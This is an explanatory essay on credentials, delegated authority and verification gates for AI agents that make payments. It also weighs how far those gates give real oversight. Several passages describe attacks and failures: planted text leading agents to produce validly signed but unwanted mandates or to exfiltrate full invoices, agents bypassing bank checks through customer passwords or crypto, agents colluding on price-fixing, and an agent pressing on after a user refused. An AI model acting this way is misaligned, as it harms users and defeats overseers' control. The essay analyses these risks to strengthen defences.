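Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out. Both serve a different purpose from AP2's mandates. A shop can be certain which company's agent it is dealing with and take the order efficiently, but still not know whether Ruth set a limit of $400.

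A shop might not want to support several systems, so the payment companies have begun to connect them. Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are working to make their agent protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). The card industry's technical body, EMVCo, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. It would let the companies involved in a payment find out what the consumer authorised, information they don't routinely share today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026).

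Public use of AP2 was very limited in mid-2026. Lumar (2026), a company that tracks how ready websites are for AI agents, found early pilots but no verified use by an outside company in a live service as of 28 July. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, had to build their own test system to study AP2's security because no complete public one existed. Long lists of corporate partners are therefore weak evidence that Ruth could use AP2 to buy a phone.

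### Authority inside a company

Ruth can give her agent permission to spend her own money, but an employee can delegate only the authority her company has given her. A valid signature from a finance director doesn't show that she may approve a $50,000 payment, or that she still works there.

Blycha and colleagues point out that current agent protocols don't show whether anyone validly granted an agent's permission. *Provable Authority*, a design published in September 2026 by the technology company ChainIT, is meant to fill this gap. The system would check each payment against the company's own record of who may do what.

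Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a company called Acme. Its record allows Jane, the finance director, to approve payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver for anything above $25,000. She may also delegate some of this power to a purchasing agent:

| Rule | Jane | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Monthly limit | None given | $25,000 |
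| Permitted suppliers | Vendors in general | Approved cloud-services companies |
| Second approver | Above $25,000 | Not needed within its limits |
| Passing on authority | To the agent, within these limits | Not allowed |

When the agent wants to pay a $3,800 invoice from an approved supplier, the system checks the current record. If the record allows the payment, the system issues a permission that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within minutes. The agent never receives the login to Acme's bank account. If Acme removed Jane's power to delegate that morning, the system should refuse the payment, even though her original signature was genuine.

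The agent can prepare a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, but Jane and a second approver must both authorise it. They approve a hash that covers details such as the amount and the supplier's bank account. If a fraudster changes the account number after Jane has approved, the hash changes and her approval no longer counts. This would help against a common fraud in which criminals impersonate a supplier and send new bank details, but only if the details change after she has approved. If the false details were already on the invoice, Jane would be approving a payment to the fraudster.

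The monthly limit is also harder to enforce when an agent makes several requests at once. Suppose Acme's agent has $5,000 left for the month and makes two $4,000 requests at the same moment. If the system only reads the balance for each request, it will read $5,000 both times and approve both. Acme will then exceed its monthly limit by $3,000.

The solution is to reserve the money before granting permission. The system handles the requests one at a time. It sets aside $4,000 for the first, which leaves $1,000, and refuses the second. If the first payment fails, it releases the reservation. The same method works when several agents share a budget, as long as they all use the same record. A limit written into each agent's credential would not be enough, because ten agents with a limit of $5,000 each could spend $50,000 in total.

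A lost connection can cause a similar error. If the agent sends a payment and gets no reply, the bank may or may not have received it. The system must find out what happened before trying again, or Acme could pay twice.

This approach fits the law of apparent authority, because a bank that checks Acme's own record relies on a statement from Acme rather than on the agent's description of itself. The A-corp credential that Arbel and colleagues propose would also let a bank check limits in a registry, though it would require a special type of company.

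The weaknesses are mostly practical. Acme would have to keep the record accurate, and many companies are slow to remove the powers of people who have changed jobs. Banks and card networks generally can't read ChainIT's permissions, so each would need extra software. ChainIT is describing its own design and reports no results from real use. Large companies already have approval limits and dual signatures in their banking systems, so they would benefit mainly when an outside party needed to check those controls.

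### Official identity schemes

Private protocols can link an action to a key, but someone has to link the key to a real person. Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance wrote in September that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026). Governments could help because they already issue the identity documents that banks trust.

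The European Union has the most developed plan. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets the user share only the details a service needs. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses, which would help companies prove who may represent them.

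These wallets identify people and organisations, not software, but an agent's credential could build on them. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see them as a foundation for agents that shop and pay. If Ruth lived in France, she could use her wallet to prove her identity and then sign a permission for her agent.

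Ruth could sign that permission with a qualified electronic signature, which the wallets must support and which has the same legal effect under EU law as a handwritten one. Only a human being can create such a signature, so the agent could carry Ruth's signed permission but never sign one itself. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which a person signs the agent's authority, software blocks any action outside it, and a tamper-evident log records what happened. Its main advantage is that European courts and offices already know how to handle delegation and qualified signatures, so they wouldn't need a new legal category for AI agents.

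The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST's digital identity guidelines cover people, and in its draft paper on AI agents, NIST requests ideas but doesn't set a standard. Neither NIST's guidelines nor the EU wallet gives an AI agent an official identity of its own today.

That may not matter much for Ruth's errands. Her bank mainly needs to know that she is the customer and that she gave this program permission. An official identity for Ruth and an ordinary key for the program would be enough for both. An official identity for the software would be more useful for tracing the company responsible for it, or for warning other banks about an agent that had caused harm.

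### What a valid credential does not prove

A credential records what Ruth agreed to, but the agent may have misunderstood her before she signed. If she asks it to "pay the electricity" and has bills from two homes, it might draft a credential for the wrong one. The payee and amount would look familiar on her phone, and she might approve them without noticing the mistake. The payment would pass every check at the bank, because it matches what she signed.

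A stranger can exploit the same weakness. AP2 protects a mandate after someone has signed it, but not the product pages and messages that the agent read beforehand. Aviv and colleagues conclude that an attacker can mislead the agent into producing a properly signed mandate for something the user didn't want, so he may not need to forge anything. If Ruth isn't present to approve the final purchase, only her original limits restrict what he can make the agent buy.

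Narrow limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. An agent that can only pay $120 to Ruth's electricity company isn't much use to a thief. One that can spend $400 at any of dozens of shops gives him many more options, but Ruth will often want her agent to have that freedom. A credential therefore protects her less when a task requires judgement than when it is routine and she knows the right answer in advance.

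A credential also doesn't show that an agent usually stays within its instructions. Hsu and colleagues propose supplying that evidence in a separate profile with three levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the firm using the agent describes how it should behave. At the middle level, the firm tests the agent in its own systems, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. Changes such as a new model or extra tools could invalidate the results. Banks could test their own agents, but it is less clear who would test the agent on Ruth's laptop, since she can change its settings at any time.

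An agent may also follow Ruth's instructions exactly and still make a choice she wouldn't have made. Suppose she lets it move up to $5,000 into any insured savings account that pays at least 4%. It chooses a one-year deposit at 4.1%, although another bank offers 4% with no restrictions on withdrawals. The deposit meets every condition she set, and the bank can prove that she signed them, but she would have chosen the other account if she had seen both.

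## Do identity and authority checks give real oversight of AI agents?

Identity and authority checks give some oversight of AI agents. They work best against an agent that needs an institution to accept its actions but has no valid permission to take them. They do much less to stop an agent that causes harm while acting within its permission. They also rely on people to supervise their agents, and in experiments people approved many requests they should have refused.

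### The case for verification gates

An AI agent can compare prices or draft a letter on its own, but it needs an institution's approval to spend money from a bank account, take out a loan or register a company. A verification gate is the point where the institution checks identity or authority before approving the act. Gates are attractive for oversight because there are far fewer banks and registries than AI agents, and many of these institutions already have a legal duty to know whom they are dealing with.

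Suppose Ruth's agent carries a credential for household bills of up to $200. Her bank could then:

- trace each payment to Ruth
- refuse anything above $200
- pause all agents' payments if thousands of agents suddenly start paying the same unknown company, while customers carry on paying by hand
- keep a record of what the agent asked for and what the bank checked
- cancel the agent's access without locking Ruth out of her account

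Much of this argument comes from three papers led by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, so that regulators could learn where, why and how agents are used, and by whom. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out what an identifier should contain. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) added separate channels for agents' traffic, ways for people to step in, and ways to undo what an agent has done.

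The infrastructure paper compares this with road safety. Training an AI model to behave well is like teaching people to drive, while gates are like traffic lights and speed cameras, which also restrain people who drive badly. A bank that caps payments at $200 can block a $3,000 payment without knowing why an agent tried to send it. This is an advantage because nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave.

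The same papers are cautious about how soon any of this could work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. For a gate to give real oversight, five things have to be true:

1. The institution can tell that an agent is present.
2. The credential belongs to that particular agent.
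3. The person named as responsible can supervise the agent, and does.
4. The agent can't get the same result by an unchecked route.
5. Someone loses by failing to check.

### Can the institution tell that an agent is present?

Mills reported in October 2026 that US banks had detected some outside agents in customers' accounts but often could not tell whether the customer was directing them. Bank executives called the situation horrifying.

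In these reports, "unauthorised" sometimes means that the customer had approved the agent but the bank hadn't, and perhaps sometimes that nobody had. If the banks can't tell which, they can't know how many agents were acting on their own. Some agents rang call centres, for example, and each may have been acting on its own or following a user's instruction to sort out a declined payment.

Morgan Stanley denied having seen rogue agents. There may have been none, or the bank may not have recognised them. The denial also does not show how many agents customers had themselves sent.

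Many makers do little to help institutions identify their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and, for 21 of them, found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could verify, and six used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. The maker of one, Browser Use, advertised that it browsed "like a human". Some of these products will have changed since.

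*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that every agent state its name, whom it represents and its purpose each time it contacts a website, with a digital signature to prevent impersonation. This would let a bank recognise agents whose makers cooperate. But an agent that didn't send this statement would still look like a human customer, and AI systems can pass some of the tests that websites use to tell people from machines.

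A website may be able to recognise agents without help from their makers. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site and recorded how six types of agent, three traditional web crawlers and some people connected to it and used it. Their software told these visitors apart with 100% accuracy, but the researchers had designed the site to bring out the differences, and the software was much less accurate when it used only a visitor's first three requests.

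A bank would also have to apply such a test to a far larger and more varied group of people. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of human logins would challenge 10,000 customers in every million. Even if the bank knew that a program was present, it would not know whether Ruth had sent it.

### Does the credential belong to this agent?

A product name is too broad to serve as an identity because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently. One may be following its user's instructions while a stranger has hijacked the other. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues attach each identifier to an "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system.

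They describe three ways to abuse an identifier. An attacker could alter it on its way to the bank, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to his own agent. Encryption and digital signatures protect against the first two. To prevent the third, the bank needs a link between the identifier and the agent's messages. The key in Ruth's electricity-bill credential would provide that link. The bank must also trust whoever issued the identifier.

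Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. The signature confirms that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't show which user sent the agent or what that user allowed it to do. Delegation credentials could supply this information once institutions accept them.

Agents that create other agents are also harder to oversee. An identifier could link each new agent to the one that created it, so that a bank could stop the whole group. But Chan and colleagues noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there was no way to tell when one agent had created another. The link would therefore depend on the cooperation of the agent or the company running it.

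Even a perfect link between a credential and an agent wouldn't stop an attacker who hijacked the agent with planted text, because the agent would still hold its genuine key.

### Does the responsible person supervise the agent?

Ruth can supervise her agent only if its maker gives her ways to monitor and stop it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that could run autonomously. For 12 agents, it found either no way to monitor use or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

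The usual safeguard is to ask the user before an important action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this safeguard with 1,053 paid testers who were using the company's programming agent. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

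Anthropic was using these figures to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on a practice project, so a mistake would not have harmed them. People may be more careful with their own savings. But low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse during the session, since the stakes didn't change.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they seem to pay more attention to larger questions that come up less often.

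*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment closer to Ruth's situation. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group of 34 people, the assistant needed approval for every action, and people approved those seven actions 40% of the time. For example, 12 people in the group let the assistant read recent bank transactions, and 11 let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

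Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. One might expect this to protect people better, since they could think about the rules before the day got busy. Instead, the group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the people who approved everything individually. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. (Late in the study, Yan assigned all new recruits to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random.)

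For a third group, an AI model reviewed each action and flagged those that needed the user's approval. It correctly referred all seven excessive actions to the users, who approved 46% of them. An automated check does little good if users often approve the excessive actions it refers to them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might well welcome even though she hadn't asked for it. It is harder to defend approval when an action breaks an explicit instruction, which is what Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested. They asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions in total, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

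| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

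More information helped reviewers, though the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 50 requests would take Ruth nearly half an hour, and she bought the agent to save time.

People do even worse when a compromised agent misleads them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks, apparently because they focused on how the agent worked and paid less attention to what it produced.

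User reports also show that approval can fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. These cases can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report the times it works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) suggests why users stop reviewing actions themselves. The commercial agents it reviewed often offered only a stream of requests or an AI reviewer that users could barely control.

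A bank should therefore be careful about treating 20 approvals in a row from Ruth as a reason to stop asking her about similar payments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. It would be better for the bank to ask rarely, about new payees and large amounts, and to show her exactly what would happen if she approved.

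### Can the agent go another way?

A bank's identity checks matter less if an agent can get what it wants somewhere else. Gong expects cryptocurrency markets to be the first testing ground for agents that deal with one another, because software can already trade through cryptocurrency wallets without a bank's identity checks. Gong doesn't suggest that these markets are safer.

An agent with a crypto wallet can still face identity checks. To turn its tokens into dollars, it would usually need an exchange that has to identify its customers. But it can buy some useful things without converting its tokens. For example, the payment system x402 lets agents pay for data and other digital services in stablecoins.

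The easiest way for an agent to avoid a bank's checks may be to log in with the customer's password. If a registered agent can spend only $200 and an agent with Ruth's password can spend everything she has, customers who register their agents get the less useful service. Chan and colleagues suggest making the official channel more attractive, for instance by letting agents make more requests there than on the website for people. They warned in 2025 that there might be little time to do this, because agents would have less need for a separate channel once they could use ordinary websites well. The October reports suggest that many agents already can.

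Software that people run themselves is harder to oversee. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues note that companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large deployments that no AI company runs. This would not cover a program small enough to run on a laptop. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, and they list participants outside this scheme as one of its limits.

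### Who loses if nobody checks?

Checks cost money and annoy customers, so an institution needs a reason to do them properly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices. It claimed to verify their privacy policies but often didn't. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A company that certified AI agents could also neglect its checks if it lost nothing when a certified agent caused harm.

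Banks already have a reason to guard against theft, because payments law makes them bear most of the losses. But when an agent exceeds its authority, the US customer probably bears the loss, so her bank has little financial reason to check whether a payment matches what she wanted, even if it could do so cheaply. If the agent maker's terms cap what she can claim, the maker has little financial reason to check either. Ruth therefore has the strongest reason to check, but the experiments on approval suggest that she won't be good at it.

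### An agent with no valid principal, and an agent with permission

If the five conditions hold, an identity and authority check can stop an agent that has no valid principal. A bank that required a current credential could turn away a program that applies for a loan with stolen details, or one that keeps trying to make payments after Ruth has cancelled its permission. The bank wouldn't need to know anything about the program's aims. It could also turn away a program that has no user and tries to open its own account, unless the program finds someone willing to act as its principal in name only.

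An authorised agent can also do harm while staying within its limits. Hossain and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to check some invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Text planted in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent has permission to send files, and the user has approved the auditor. Only the file's contents break the user's instruction, and an identity check doesn't examine them.

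The harm is even harder to notice when the steps take place at different institutions. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to find a cheaper mortgage but to keep her medical spending private. The agent downloads her bank statements through read-only access and sends them to a lender. Neither the bank nor the lender knows what she told the agent, so the bank sees a permitted download and the lender sees documents from a genuine applicant.

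This can happen without anyone planting text. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the workspace they had allowed but did more than they expected. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

Authorised agents can also cause harm together. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different organisations could cooperate on something unlawful, such as price-fixing. Each agent might have a named owner, a valid credential and normal-looking transactions. The credentials would help investigators find the owners afterwards, but they would not stop the agents from colluding.

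Preventing this kind of harm requires checks on the combined effect of an agent's actions. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which information went into each file, without relying on the agent's own account. In their tests, it detected 89% of 120 harmful steps. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the share of attempts that ended in harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent, though that agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

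A monitor like this has to follow the whole task, so it would be better to run it at the agent's maker or on the user's computer than at a bank. The bank's spending cap would still help if the monitor missed something. Neither the cap nor an identity check would affect an agent that harassed someone or spread false stories, because it wouldn't need an account to do so.

### Privacy

An identifier that Ruth's agent used everywhere could link her activity at her bank, at her doctor's office and on the websites she reads. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that losing anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Leaked records could also show attackers which agents were worth hijacking and which services those agents used.

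They reply that an institution doesn't always need to see the user's name. A trusted organisation could hold it and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. Or the credential could prove only that a real person was responsible. Either approach would keep Ruth's name from curious shops, but an organisation holding the names would know a great deal about her and be an obvious target for thieves.

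How much an identity check intrudes on privacy depends mostly on where it is required. Ruth's bank already knows who she is, so a credential that names her reveals little more. A news site or support forum that demanded one would intrude much more. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and consider identifiers most justified where AI could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions.

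### Exclusion

People without the right documents or a recent phone would find it hard to get a credential. Hobbyists who build their own agents might have no company to vouch for them. Software that detects agents might also flag disabled customers who browse with assistive technology.

As a compromise, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that agents without an identifier should still have access, but that a payment service could limit how often they make requests. This limit would work well against a program that tried to make thousands of small payments, but it wouldn't stop a single $40,000 transfer, which needs only one request. A bank could accept unidentified agents for read-only access and small payments, and require a stronger check for large ones. It would also have to give customers who couldn't pass that check another way to pay, such as visiting a branch.

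### Market power

A company that decides which agents get access can also use that power against competitors. The banks that restricted outside agents are building their own assistants, and a payment company that issues credentials could favour agents made by its partners. Almost all the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* already rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If those companies also decided which agents counted as trustworthy, a small developer might depend on the same firm for its model and for permission to operate.

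The index points out that concentration helps oversight in one way, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. But a fault in one of those models could affect many agents with valid credentials at once. Open standards would reduce the gatekeepers' power by letting a developer get a credential from more than one issuer, but a bank could still refuse to accept it. Addressing that would require the bank to publish its requirements, apply them to its own assistant and give rejected developers somewhere to appeal.
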